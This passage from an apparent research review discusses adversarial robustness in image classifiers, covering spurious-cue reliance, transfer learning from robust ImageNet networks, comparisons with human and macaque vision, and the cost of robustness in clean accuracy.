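An ℓ∞ perturbation lowers the averages of the core and spurious features by the same amount, which is proportionally more for the weaker feature. As a rough example, suppose the label is +1, the core feature has a mean of 2, and the spurious feature has a mean of 3 when it matches the label and −3 when it doesn't. If the spurious feature matches 75% of the time, its overall average is 1.5. A perturbation of 0.5 lowers the core average from 2 to 1.5 and the spurious average from 1.5 to 1. The core average rises from 1.33 to 1.5 times the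 spurious one, so the new classifier should rely more on the core feature. If the spurious feature matches 95% of the time, its average is 2.7, and the same perturbation lowers it to 2.2. The spurious average then rises from 1.35 to 1.47 times the core one, so the new classifier should rely more on the spurious feature.

Wang and colleagues checked their results on artificial data with two features. Both the two-stage method and ordinary adversarial training closely matched the theory, so the results are less likely to be a product of the two-stage simplification. However, the classifiers were all linear, and the perturbation budget in the theoretical comparison was only 0.01, while the means ranged from 0.5 to 3.

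The comparison also doesn't distinguish the effect of separability from that of scale, the property that Moayeri and colleagues emphasize. Wang and colleagues gave every feature a variance of 1, so a feature with a larger mean both separated the classes better and was harder to perturb. Multiplying a feature by ten leaves its separability unchanged, but an ℓ∞ attacker needs a perturbation ten times as large to have the same effect. Testing features with different variances would show which property matters more.

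### Choosing a training method

If a network must be robust and its training data may contain a misleading cue, both analyses suggest that ℓ2 training is riskier than ℓ∞ training. They suggest that ℓ∞ training is also risky if the cue is large, easy to recognise and almost always present, as the backgrounds in Waterbirds are. If the cue is weaker than the core features, or often absent, ℓ∞ training may do no harm and could help. In either case, the network needs testing on images where the cue and the label disagree, because neither clean nor robust accuracy on ordinary test images will reveal whether it relies on the cue.

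Sagawa and colleagues used a more direct remedy, training a network to minimize the loss on whichever group it was currently doing worst on. This method raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6% with the same strong weight penalty that had reduced it to 21.3%. It requires knowing which group each training image belongs to, and it isn't designed to make the network locally robust.

The predictions about bias and separability remain untested on real images. Wang and colleagues used only artificial data because separability is hard to measure or control in photographs. The Waterbirds tests used a single strength of bias and trained only the final layer on Waterbirds images, without attacks. A better test would adversarially train whole networks on several versions of Waterbirds, with the share of matching backgrounds ranging from perhaps 60% to 95%. Some versions could also fade the backgrounds towards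 grey to make the cue smaller. If Wang and colleagues are right, ℓ∞ training should improve accuracy on unusual combinations in some of these versions and reduce it in others.

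## Do robust networks transfer better to new tasks?

Someone who wants to identify aircraft from a few thousand photographs usually adapts a network already trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet, rather than training one from scratch. This is called transfer learning. In fixed-feature transfer, they freeze the network and train only a new final layer on its representations. In full fine-tuning, they update all the weights on the new data, which takes more computation but usually gives higher accuracy.

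Robust ImageNet networks are often better starting points for new tasks than standard ones, even though they are less accurate on ImageNet. The advantage is large for low-resolution pictures, especially when there are few training images, and mostly small otherwise. The robustness tends to fade during ordinary fine-tuning.

### Twelve datasets

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and two wider ResNet-50s on ImageNet. They trained each network normally and also adversarially with nine ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5, then transferred the networks to 12 datasets, including photos of aircraft, food and pets. For each dataset, they chose the best architecture and budget using one set of random seeds and measured accuracy using another.

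With fixed features, the best robust network had higher average accuracy than the best standard one on all 12 datasets. The gains were 21 points on CIFAR-100 (60.1% to 81.2%) and 14 points on CIFAR-10 (81.3% to 95.5%), but averaged less than 3 points on the other ten. With full fine-tuning, the robust networks were significantly better on eight datasets, with no clear difference on the other four. The largest gain was 3 points, on CIFAR-100, and the average gain was below 1 point.

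Salman and colleagues also used robust networks as starting points for systems that locate objects in a picture. Average precision rose from 52.8 to 53.9 on one benchmark and from 39.8 to 40.1 on another. The first gain may be partly luck, because they compared the best of twelve robust networks with a single standard one.

Some of the smaller gains with fixed features may not come from robustness either. The widest standard network scored 65.0% on Food and 79.8% on CIFAR-10. The same architecture, trained for robustness with a budget of 0.01, scored 69.3% and 89.9%. Spread evenly over the 150,528 pixel values of an ImageNet picture, that budget allows each value to change by about 1/150 of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed (77.9% to 78.0%), and the other three architectures showed no similar jump in transfer accuracy. Something else probably differs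 between this standard network and its robust counterparts, although Salman and colleagues used the same training procedure for all of them.

This matters because the best results on four of the datasets (Food, Birdsnap, Caltech-256 and SUN397) come from that architecture. On the ResNet-50, even the best budget improved results on those four by less than a point. Salman and colleagues also report that wider robust networks transfer better while wider standard ones don't, and that comparison depends on the same standard network.

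### The best budget

The CIFAR gains are more convincing because they appear in every architecture and grow gradually with the budget. The table gives the ResNet-50's accuracy with fixed features and its ImageNet accuracy.

| ℓ2 budget | 0 (standard) | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet itself | 75.8% | 74.8% | 70.4% | 62.8% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 85.4% | 92.9% | 94.8% | 94.2% |
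| CIFAR-100 | 57.9% | 65.6% | 77.1% | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| Aircraft | 37.3% | 38.8% | 41.8% | 39.3% | 37.7% |
| Caltech-101 | 89.0% | 90.5% | 91.1% | 87.4% | 84.4% |
| Food | 65.5% | 65.0% | 62.9% | 58.9% | 55.8% |
| Pets | 90.9% | 91.1% | 87.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% |

Salman and colleagues explain this by arguing that higher ImageNet accuracy and greater robustness each improve transfer when the other is held fixed. Raising the budget increases robustness but lowers accuracy, so the best budget is usually an intermediate one. To check the effect of accuracy, they trained six other architectures with a budget of 3 and fine-tuned them fully on CIFAR-10. ImageNet accuracy accounted for 97% of the variation in transfer accuracy among these networks, compared with 79% among standard ones.

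The best budget also depends on how small the differences between the new classes are. Suppose a single pixel determines the label, and its value differs by 0.5 between the two classes. A network trained to ignore changes of up to 1 will miss the difference, but one trained with a budget of 0.1 can still use it. Telling cat and dog breeds apart may also depend on small details, which would explain why large budgets do so much harm on Pets.

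Enlarging CIFAR's small pictures to ImageNet's size turns each pixel into a block of several pixels. To test whether this explains the CIFAR results, Salman and colleagues shrank all the datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. The results on the other datasets then resembled those on CIFAR. On Caltech-101, for example, the standard ResNet-50 scored 56.6% with fixed features, and the robust one with a budget of 3 scored 78.9%. At the original resolution, the standard network had been slightly better.

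Salman and colleagues take this as tentative support for their explanation based on fine differences. But enlarged pictures are also blurry, and Yin and colleagues found that robust networks handle blur better. So the large CIFAR gains may come mostly from tolerating blur, and less from features that suit new tasks in general. A standard network pretrained on blurred ImageNet photos would be a useful control.

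### Learning from a few images

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, studied transfer to tasks with little training data. They fine-tuned one standard and three robust ResNet-50s on between 100 images and the full training set, repeating most runs with several random seeds. They varied how many layers they updated and got the best results with the last nine convolutional layers and the final layer. The table compares the standard network with the one trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

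| Training images | House numbers, standard | House numbers, robust | KMNIST, standard | KMNIST, robust | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.5% | 37.9% | 34.3% | 51.8% | 48.5% | 51.9% |
| 800 | 49.2% | 71.2% | 63.0% | 79.7% | 74.2% | 78.7% |
| 3,200 | 74.3% | 85.6% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 83.8% | 87.6% |
| 12,800 | 88.7% | 92.9% | 94.3% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 93.2% |
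| All | 95.3% | 96.0% | 98.1% | 98.4% | 95.4% | 95.9% |

On house numbers, the robust network reached 71% accuracy with 800 images, while the standard one needed more than 1,600. The advantage almost disappeared with the full training sets. With that much data, transfer isn't always worthwhile, since a network trained from scratch beat both transferred networks on house numbers (96.5%) and KMNIST (99.0%).

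Transfer also depended on the budget. A network trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 had only 47.9% accuracy on ImageNet and transferred worse to CIFAR-100 than the standard network whenever there were at least 3,200 training images. An earlier study found that a robust ImageNet network transferred worse to both CIFAR datasets. Utrera and colleagues point out that this study used an ℓ∞ budget of 5/255, whereas their best results came from ℓ2 training.

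They also pretrained a network on images with random noise added instead of attacks. It transferred better than the standard network but clearly worse than the adversarially trained ones, so exposure to altered images explains only part of the gain. However, stronger noise might have helped more. They limited the noise to the same Euclidean length as the attacks, which is only about 2/255 per pixel value when spread across the image. For adversarial pretraining, a one-step attack worked nearly as well as a 20-step one.

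All six of their datasets contain images about the size of CIFAR's, so these results may also depend on low resolution. Utrera and colleagues used larger photos, from Caltech-101, but only after shrinking them or filtering out high frequencies. The robust network led by 4.6 points in both cases.

### Why would robust features transfer?

Li, Wang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that non-robust features are mostly shortcuts for one classification task. If so, losing them should do little harm to a network's performance on other tasks. Two further explanations are more specific about what the network gains.

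In *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020) ask why representation inversion can roughly recover an image from a robust network's representation when robust training should make the network discard details. They distinguish the information that a representation contains from its effective information, the part that would remain if noise like that of training disturbed the weights. Adversarial training lowers the effective information, but details that the original classifier ignored may still be in the representation, where a new final layer can use them.

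Their analysis also suggests why random noise helps less than attacks. Let λ be the representation's sensitivity in the input direction where it is most sensitive. A small attack of length ε can change the representation's distribution by about

(ε² / 2) · λ.

For random noise of the same length, the average sensitivity over all directions replaces λ. If a representation of an ImageNet picture were equally sensitive in 100 of the 150,528 directions and insensitive in the rest, the noise would have about 1/1,500 of the attack's effect. Training on noise would therefore reduce the sensitivity much less.

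Terzi and colleagues tested transfer by training new final layers on robust networks that had been trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Robustness helped more when the new task was less like the old one. This agrees with Utrera and colleagues' large gains on house numbers and Japanese characters. It fits less well with Salman and colleagues' gains on CIFAR-10, whose classes are close to ImageNet's, but CIFAR-10's low resolution could explain the mismatch.

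Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, proved a benefit in a linear model that learns from several source tasks. In each task, an input is

x = y · μ + noise,

where y is +1 or −1 and μ is the task's own direction. The inputs have many dimensions, but the directions for all the tasks lie in a small shared subspace. The learner estimates one direction β per source task, with length at most 1, and combines them to find the subspace. After that, a new task requires learning only a few numbers.

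Ordinary training gives every task's estimate a length of 1, however unreliable it is. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, 10,000 examples per task, and noise with variance 1 in each dimension. The average of y · x, called m, then equals μ plus an error of length about 1. If μ has length 1, the estimated direction is off by about 45 degrees, but if μ has length 10, it is off by only 6. Under an ℓ2 attack with budget ε, training minimizes

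−β · m + ε‖β‖.

If m is shorter than ε, the best β is zero. With a budget of ε = 2, this happens for the unreliable tasks, where m has length 1.4. The learner then uses only the reliable tasks and finds the shared subspace more accurately. This works only if the reliable tasks together cover the whole subspace.

Deng and colleagues show that adversarial training gives no advantage when all the source tasks are equally reliable, because ordinary training is already close to the best possible. Their theory also shows how a representation can improve while accuracy on the source tasks gets worse. The theory is harder to apply to ImageNet, a single task with 1,000 classes. Something similar could happen there if some classes have much clearer signals than others, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

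### Does the robustness transfer too?

A new classifier trained on a robust network's fixed features should inherit some robustness. Suppose an attack can move the representation by at most 0.5, and the difference between two classes' weights has length 2. The gap between their scores can then change by at most 1, so any image with a larger gap keeps its label. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) proves a related result, that the new task's loss under attack is bounded by its clean loss plus a measure of how far attacks can move the representation. But if the new classes are hard to tell apart, the gaps will be small, so stable features won't guarantee much.

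A model can also learn a new task from examples in its input, without changing any weights. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that a deep enough linear transformer, adversarially pretrained on a family of artificial classification tasks, approaches the best possible robust accuracy on new tasks from that family, using only clean examples. Standard pretraining doesn't achieve this even with unlimited data. However, adversarial pretraining can lower clean accuracy, and the proof covers only linear transformers and normally distributed classes.

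Ordinary fine-tuning is less favourable. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) transferred a robust ImageNet network to the CIFAR datasets. The transferred network was less robust than one adversarially trained on the new data, but more accurate on clean images. With very few images per class, it was both more robust and more accurate. Utrera and colleagues summarize the study as showing that networks lose more of their robustness as more layers are fine-tuned.

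*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand et al., 2025) fine-tuned 231 vision transformers with seven methods and measured their robustness throughout training, using PGD attacks with a budget of 1/255. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps for several methods. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10%. The early rise is expected, because the new final layer starts out random and robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. The later fall means the networks became easier to attack as they adapted to the new data.

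The fall was steeper on datasets whose classes resemble each other, such as bird species, than on CIFAR-10. Methods that changed only a small part of the network often gave a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than methods that updated every weight. But these networks had standard pretraining, so they had little robustness to lose. Li and colleagues leave adversarially trained networks, which might behave differently, to future work.

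### Against stronger pretraining

Salman and colleagues' clearest results come from ResNets. Their six other architectures, including DenseNet and MobileNet, also transferred better to both CIFAR datasets after robust training. On the five other datasets reported for these six, the robust version did worse in 29 of 30 comparisons. The budget of 3 was probably too large for those datasets, so these results mainly show that a robust network can easily be a worse starting point if its budget isn't tuned.

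Standard networks have also improved since 2020, partly through larger pretraining datasets. Li and colleagues used vision transformers pretrained on 14 million images, which reached about 90% accuracy on Caltech-256, compared with 87.9% for the best robust network in Salman and colleagues' study. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured accuracy differently. Still, robust training had added only 1.4 points on Caltech-256, and a larger pretraining dataset might add more.

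*A Guide to Robust Generalization* includes a more direct comparison, though only of adversarially fine-tuned networks. It ranks 80 combinations of pretrained network and training loss by their combined results on clean and altered images. When fine-tuning lasted only five epochs, or updated only the final layer, networks with robust pretraining took the top three places. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best robustly pretrained network came ninth. A ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, came first after standard pretraining on the larger version of ImageNet. Its average accuracy across the tests was 66%, while the best results in the other two settings were about 41% and 43%.

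This comparison favours standard pretraining, though, because the winning ConvNeXt was pretrained on a larger dataset, while all five robust networks were pretrained only on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Adversarially pretraining the same ConvNeXt on the larger dataset would show how much of its lead comes from the extra data.

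## Do robust networks see more as people and animals do?

People don't notice the tiny changes to an image that fool a standard network. Robust training makes networks more like people in this respect, and researchers have asked whether it also does so in others, such as recognising a cat from its outline alone, as people often can. Some compare the labels that people and networks give to the same images, while others compare a network's internal units with recordings from monkeys' brains. In most of these tests, robust networks match people or monkeys more closely than standard networks do, but large differences remain, and some networks match them about as closely without adversarial training.

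### Shape and texture

The cue-conflict test uses images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The score is called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

If a network labels 200 images by their shape, 600 by their texture and 200 as something else, its shape bias is 25%. People mostly label images by shape.

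In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen gave this test to matched pairs of ImageNet networks, where the robust ones were trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. They also altered photos that both networks in a pair had labelled correctly and measured how many each network still got right.

| | AlexNet, standard | AlexNet, robust | GoogLeNet, standard | GoogLeNet, robust | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, robust |
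|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | 26.4% | 65.3% | 25.1% | 65.6% | 22.2% | 70.4% |
| Accuracy, shuffled patches | 34.6% | 16.9% | 49.7% | 31.2% | 58.0% | 34.5% |
| Accuracy, random textures | 6.3% | 9.1% | 13.7% | 12.5% | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| Accuracy, black and white only | 20.1% | 35.3% | 43.5% | 44.6% | 17.0% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy, silhouettes | 7.7% | 9.3% | 10.2% | 24.1% | 4.0% | 22.3% |
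| Accuracy, ImageNet-C | 35.1% | 44.9% | 58.3% | 38.8% | 56.9% | 48.8% |

Robust training more than doubled the shape bias of every architecture tested. Cutting a photo into square patches and shuffling them, which destroys the object's shape, lowered the accuracy of robust networks more than that of standard ones. The robust networks mostly did better than standard ones when the texture was missing or misleading, though they still mislabelled more than three quarters of the silhouettes.

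Although the robust networks relied more on shape, their internal units changed in a less human-like way, with fewer detecting whole objects. Chen and colleagues labelled each unit by comparing the parts of images it responded to with regions that people had outlined and named. The robust GoogLeNet had 20% fewer object detectors than the standard one, but 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors. In AlexNet, robust training removed 30 dog detectors and added 40 sky detectors.

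The researchers switched off the units one at a time and counted how many cue-conflict answers changed. Switching off a texture detector in the standard AlexNet changed almost twice as many texture answers as shape answers, but in the robust one it changed about as many of each. The robust network apparently bases its shape answers on simple, general-purpose patterns, so it may reach the same answer as a person in a different way.

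A network can also get a strong shape bias without adversarial training. A ResNet-50 trained only on images with randomized textures had a shape bias of 81%, higher than any of the robust networks. After further training on ordinary ImageNet photos, it chose texture 80% of the time.

### Does a shape bias help with unfamiliar images?

Shape bias rose in all three architectures, but accuracy on ImageNet-C rose only in AlexNet. This casts doubt on many researchers' assumption that a network with a stronger shape bias will cope better with unfamiliar images.

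*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) tested the assumption without adversarial training. Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 kinds of altered image, such as rotated or darkened ones, then tested the networks on 17 unfamiliar datasets. Networks with a stronger shape bias usually did better on the five datasets that changed an image's style, for example by turning it into a sketch, but they did worse on the twelve with noise, blur and other damage. One of those five was the cue-conflict set, which is also used to measure shape bias, so part of the benefit there follows from how shape bias is measured.

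Adversarial training, by contrast, raises shape bias and also tends to help with noise and blur, as Yin and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. If shape bias caused that gain, it should also have helped Golpayegani and colleagues' networks with noise. Reduced sensitivity to fine detail is a better explanation. Some simple alterations to the training images improved accuracy on both damaged images and style changes. For example, shifting the images sideways raised accuracy from 43.0% to 46.8% on the damaged images and from 28.9% to 33.2% on the style changes.

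### Can people recognise what a network treats as the same?

Metamers are physically different mixtures of light that look exactly the same colour to a person. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. Like Engstrom and colleagues, they used a form of representation inversion, but they started from random noise, matched a natural photo's activations at many layers, and measured whether people could recognise the results. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photo's far better than those of random pairs of photos matched each other, and the network gave both images the same label. If a network ignores only differences that don't matter to people, people should recognise its metamers.

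In the experiments, each image appeared for 0.3 seconds and people chose one of 16 categories. They were right about 89% of the time or more for natural photos, compared with the 6% expected from guessing. With metamers from the last layers of ten standard networks, people's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. Many of these images looked like noise, although the networks classified them as easily as the original photos.

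Feather and colleagues then tested five adversarially trained networks, and people recognised the metamers of all five significantly more often than those of standard networks. The effect was large, accounting in each comparison for more than 85% of the variation left after allowing for other factors. But people still recognised the late-layer metamers less often than natural photos, even though they had only 16 options to choose from, which makes badly distorted images easier to guess.

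Training on random perturbations of the same size didn't have this benefit. Training on images with randomized textures didn't either, so a strong shape bias isn't enough to make metamers recognisable. Forcing a standard network's metamers to be smooth helped, but less than adversarial training did. In networks that recognise spoken words, adversarial training also usually made the metamers easier for people to understand.

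However, more robust networks didn't reliably have more recognisable metamers. Robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73 across 26 image networks, but mostly because of the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31, which wasn't statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified AlexNets that were about equally robust, neither of them adversarially trained. One filtered out fine detail before each step that shrinks the image, and the other began with filters modelled on the visual cortex. People recognised the first network's metamers much more often, mainly those from its middle layers.

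Metamers that people couldn't recognise were usually unrecognisable to other networks too. This suggests that each standard network ignores differences that people and other networks respond to, and that adversarial training removes some of these quirks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) applies this idea by generating metamers from several networks together, which rules out images that match only because of a quirk in one network.

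### The first stage of the visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Many of its neurons respond to edges at a particular angle and scale. To compare a network with V1, researchers show the same images to both and fit a weighted sum of the network's units to each neuron's activity. They then test how well the sum predicts the neuron's response to new images.

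*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations* (Dapello, Marques et al., 2020) compared 30 ImageNet networks with recordings from 102 neurons in macaque primary visual cortex (V1). Networks that predicted V1 responses better were also more accurate under adversarial attack, with a correlation of 0.85. The three adversarially trained networks predicted V1 best, but the correlation was still 0.73 without them. The attacks were very weak, with an ℓ∞ budget of about a quarter of 1/255, because stronger ones would have reduced most standard networks' accuracy to nearly zero.

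*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum, spatial frequency preference and predictivity* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) found a similar correlation, 0.77, with 40 networks and a different set of 166 neurons. The robust network also predicted V1 significantly better in both matched pairs, one of ResNet-18s and one of ResNet-50s.

One likely reason is that robust networks rely less on fine detail. Kong and colleagues showed the networks striped patches of different widths and recorded which width each unit responded to most strongly. Many units in standard networks responded most strongly to the finest stripes, but relatively few V1 neurons do. Robust training raised the score for similarity to V1 on this measure from 0.763 to 0.817 for the ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 for the ResNet-18. The ResNet-18's gain is smaller than the variation between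 repeated measurements of the same network, which was almost 0.04.

Their other comparison concerns how a layer's activity is distributed over different patterns. If the patterns are ranked by how much they vary between images, the variance of the nth is roughly proportional to

n^(−α).

In V1, α is about 1, so the 100th pattern has about a tenth of the variance of the 10th. With a smaller α, more of the activity represents fine detail. A theory of neural coding predicts that when α is below 1, tiny changes to an image can cause very large changes in the response. Robust networks generally had a higher α than standard networks of the same architecture, but still far below 1. Across all 40 networks, α had a correlation of only 0.36 with robust accuracy, and the correlation depended on how the researchers matched the networks to V1.

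A network doesn't need adversarial training to resemble V1. Dapello and colleagues built a fixed set of filters with the angles, sizes and random noise that earlier researchers had measured in V1 neurons. The filters explained 37.5% of the variance in the neurons' responses, more than any network with standard ImageNet training and about as much as the adversarially trained ones. Putting the filters in front of an ordinary network also raised that network's accuracy under weak attacks.

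The size of that robustness benefit is disputed. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tried to run AutoAttack on seven networks with this front end, but the attack didn't work on them. They suspect that the networks interfere with the gradients and that earlier tests overestimated their robustness. Dapello and colleagues had tried to prevent this by averaging the gradient over ten samples of the noise at each step, and sufficiently strong attacks did reduce accuracy to zero. The failed AutoAttack runs don't show which view is right, but they leave the front end's match to V1 better established than its robustness.

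### Neurons that recognise objects

The inferior temporal (IT) cortex is a later stage of the visual system that helps monkeys and people recognise objects. Single IT neurons often respond most strongly to particular kinds of object. Researchers had expected tiny image changes to have little effect on these neurons' responses.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, attacked these neurons directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's IT and used a robust ResNet-50 to predict how each site would respond. Each day they designed image changes to push the predicted response as far up or down as possible, showed the images to the monkey, and retrained the model on the results. They measured

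sensitivity = largest change in response / standard deviation of the response to ordinary images.

The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in the last layer of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the same kind of units in two robust networks. The neurons may be more sensitive than measured, because the researchers had to attack them through an imperfect model but could attack the networks directly.

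The changes to the images were small. At a Euclidean length of 1, people could tell an altered image from the original only 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. At a length of about 4, on average, a change could make a site respond as strongly to an image from the category that normally excited it least as to images from the category that excited it most. At a length of 10, altered images from the least exciting category produced 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most exciting category.

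Guo and colleagues asked how vision can seem so robust when visual neurons are so sensitive. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that this is no paradox, because the brain may identify an object from the combined activity of many neurons. An attack could then change one neuron's response without changing what the monkey sees. They assume that the attacks didn't fool the monkey, which the experiment didn't test. Their objection also applies to the networks, since robust single units don't guarantee a robust network. The experiment shows that robust training brings single units close to real neurons in sensitivity, but it can't show whether monkeys and robust networks make the same mistakes.

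### Using a robust network to change what people see

If robust networks see as people do, an image change that fools a robust network should also fool people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this with standard and robust ResNet-50s in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used each network to alter photos from nine broad categories, such as dogs, birds and insects. People saw each image for 0.2 seconds and chose a category.

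The largest changes in the main comparison had a Euclidean length of 30. Random noise of that length doesn't stop people from recognising objects, and two ImageNet photos typically differ by about 130. Changes designed with a robust network, trained at a budget of 3, made people choose a different category about 90% of the time, while those designed with a standard network had almost no effect.

The researchers could also steer people towards a chosen category. With the same network and a length of 30, people chose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Blending in part of a real photo from the intended category had no such effect at that length. The training budget mattered here too. A network trained at a budget of 1 steered people much less effectively than one trained at 3, and raising the budget to 10 brought no further improvement.

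These changes are much larger than those in most research on robustness. A change of length 30, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, shifts every pixel value by about 8% of its range, which is easily visible. Guo and colleagues had pointed out that with a length above 20, one can fool people just by pasting an object into the picture. But the robust network's changes began to steer people at a length of about 9.

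The experiment adds behavioural evidence that robust networks' gradients follow features that people use, an idea earlier studies had mostly illustrated with pictures. But people needed changes about twice as large as a second robust network did to be fooled equally often. Gaziv and colleagues didn't test networks that filter out fine detail or start with V1-like filters, so we don't know whether those networks could also be used to change what people see.

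### Does one kind of likeness predict another?

Hoak and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 118 networks with ℓ∞ budgets of up to 1/255, then compared the networks' robust accuracy with their scores on 106 tests from Brain-Score, a public collection of comparisons between networks and primate vision. The average score on the neural tests explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy, a correlation of about 0.36. The average behavioural score explained at most 7%, and only at the smallest budget. At the larger budgets, scores on many individual behavioural tests correlated negatively with robustness.

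A few tests did predict robustness well, including those of shape bias and of how V1 and the next visual area, V2, respond to pictures of textures. These results support the findings on shape and on V1, but not a general claim that more robust networks are more like people. A high average score could hide large differences in the few respects that matter for robustness.

Predicting brain activity is also a weak test of whether a network sees as people do. Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well networks predicted activity in four areas of the visual cortex and how often people recognised the networks' metamers. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* reports a related problem with models of people's brain responses. All the models predicted responses to new photos well, with correlations above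 0.46, but changes too small for people to see, at a budget of 3/255, often altered the predictions dramatically. The models differed far more in their vulnerability to these changes than in their accuracy on ordinary photos.

Recording people's brain activity while they look at those altered photos would show which models are wrong. If a model predicts a large change but the recorded response stays the same, the model depends on details that the brain ignores. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that some of the predicted changes could be real, at least for single neurons.

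## What gets worse when a network is made robust?

Robust networks usually label fewer ordinary images correctly than standard ones, and they lose the most accuracy on classes that were already hard. Some also reveal more about which images were in their training data. Better methods and more data reduce these problems, but some loss of accuracy on ordinary images remains, and it can make a robust network look better than it is on other measures.

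### Clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks from RobustBench with published results for standard networks. The newest robust network dates from 2024. The second column of the table covers only the robust networks for which Bunzel found a standard result with exactly the same architecture.

| Dataset and budget | Average loss of clean accuracy, same architecture | Most robust network, clean accuracy | Most robust network, robust accuracy | Best standard network |
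|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.9 points | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 4.0 points | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 14.0 points | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.5 points | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Comparing robust networks with the best standard network exaggerates how much worse robustness makes them, because the standard network may have a better architecture or far more training data. Comparing networks with the same architecture is fairer but may understate the effect, because about a quarter of the ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 networks had extra training data, and for ImageNet Bunzel used standard results from older training recipes.

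Extra data has clearly reduced the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, report 95.2% clean accuracy for standard training and 87.3% for ordinary adversarial training. They then used a standard network to label 500,000 unlabelled photos and adversarially trained a new network on these and the original data. Its clean accuracy was 91.8%, and its accuracy under a PGD attack was 58.5%, up from 45.8% for ordinary adversarial training. The extra photos also raised the clean accuracy of standard training to 96.4%, so the gap in clean accuracy between the two methods shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6 when both used the extra photos.

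Training on generated images has raised clean accuracy further. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the previous CIFAR-10 leader on 300 million generated images, and it reached 93.68% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust networks rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, almost entirely without extra data. Much of that gain probably comes from newer architectures, which have also made standard networks more accurate.

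### Is the loss unavoidable?

In an artificial task designed by Tsipras and colleagues, an accurate classifier has to use weak features that an attacker can flip, so no amount of data removes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general result that such data distributions exist. Researchers disagree about whether photographs follow such a distribution.

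Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that accuracy and robustness aren't inherently in conflict. They found that CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance, nearly seven times the usual attack budget of 0.031. If all possible images were separated this way, a classifier that picked the class with the nearest possible image would classify an attacked cat image correctly, because the image would be at most 0.031 from the nearest cat and at least 0.181 from any other class. Yang and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least twice the attack budget apart.

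This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two images with thousands of pixel values nearly always differ a lot in at least one of them. In the artificial task, with 10,000 weak features and 50,000 examples, any two examples from different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 on some feature, which is over 60 times the attacker's limit of 0.06. A sample from that task would easily pass the separation test, even though the task has a provable trade-off. The theorem also assumes that the classifier knows every possible image of each class, whereas a real network has to learn from examples.

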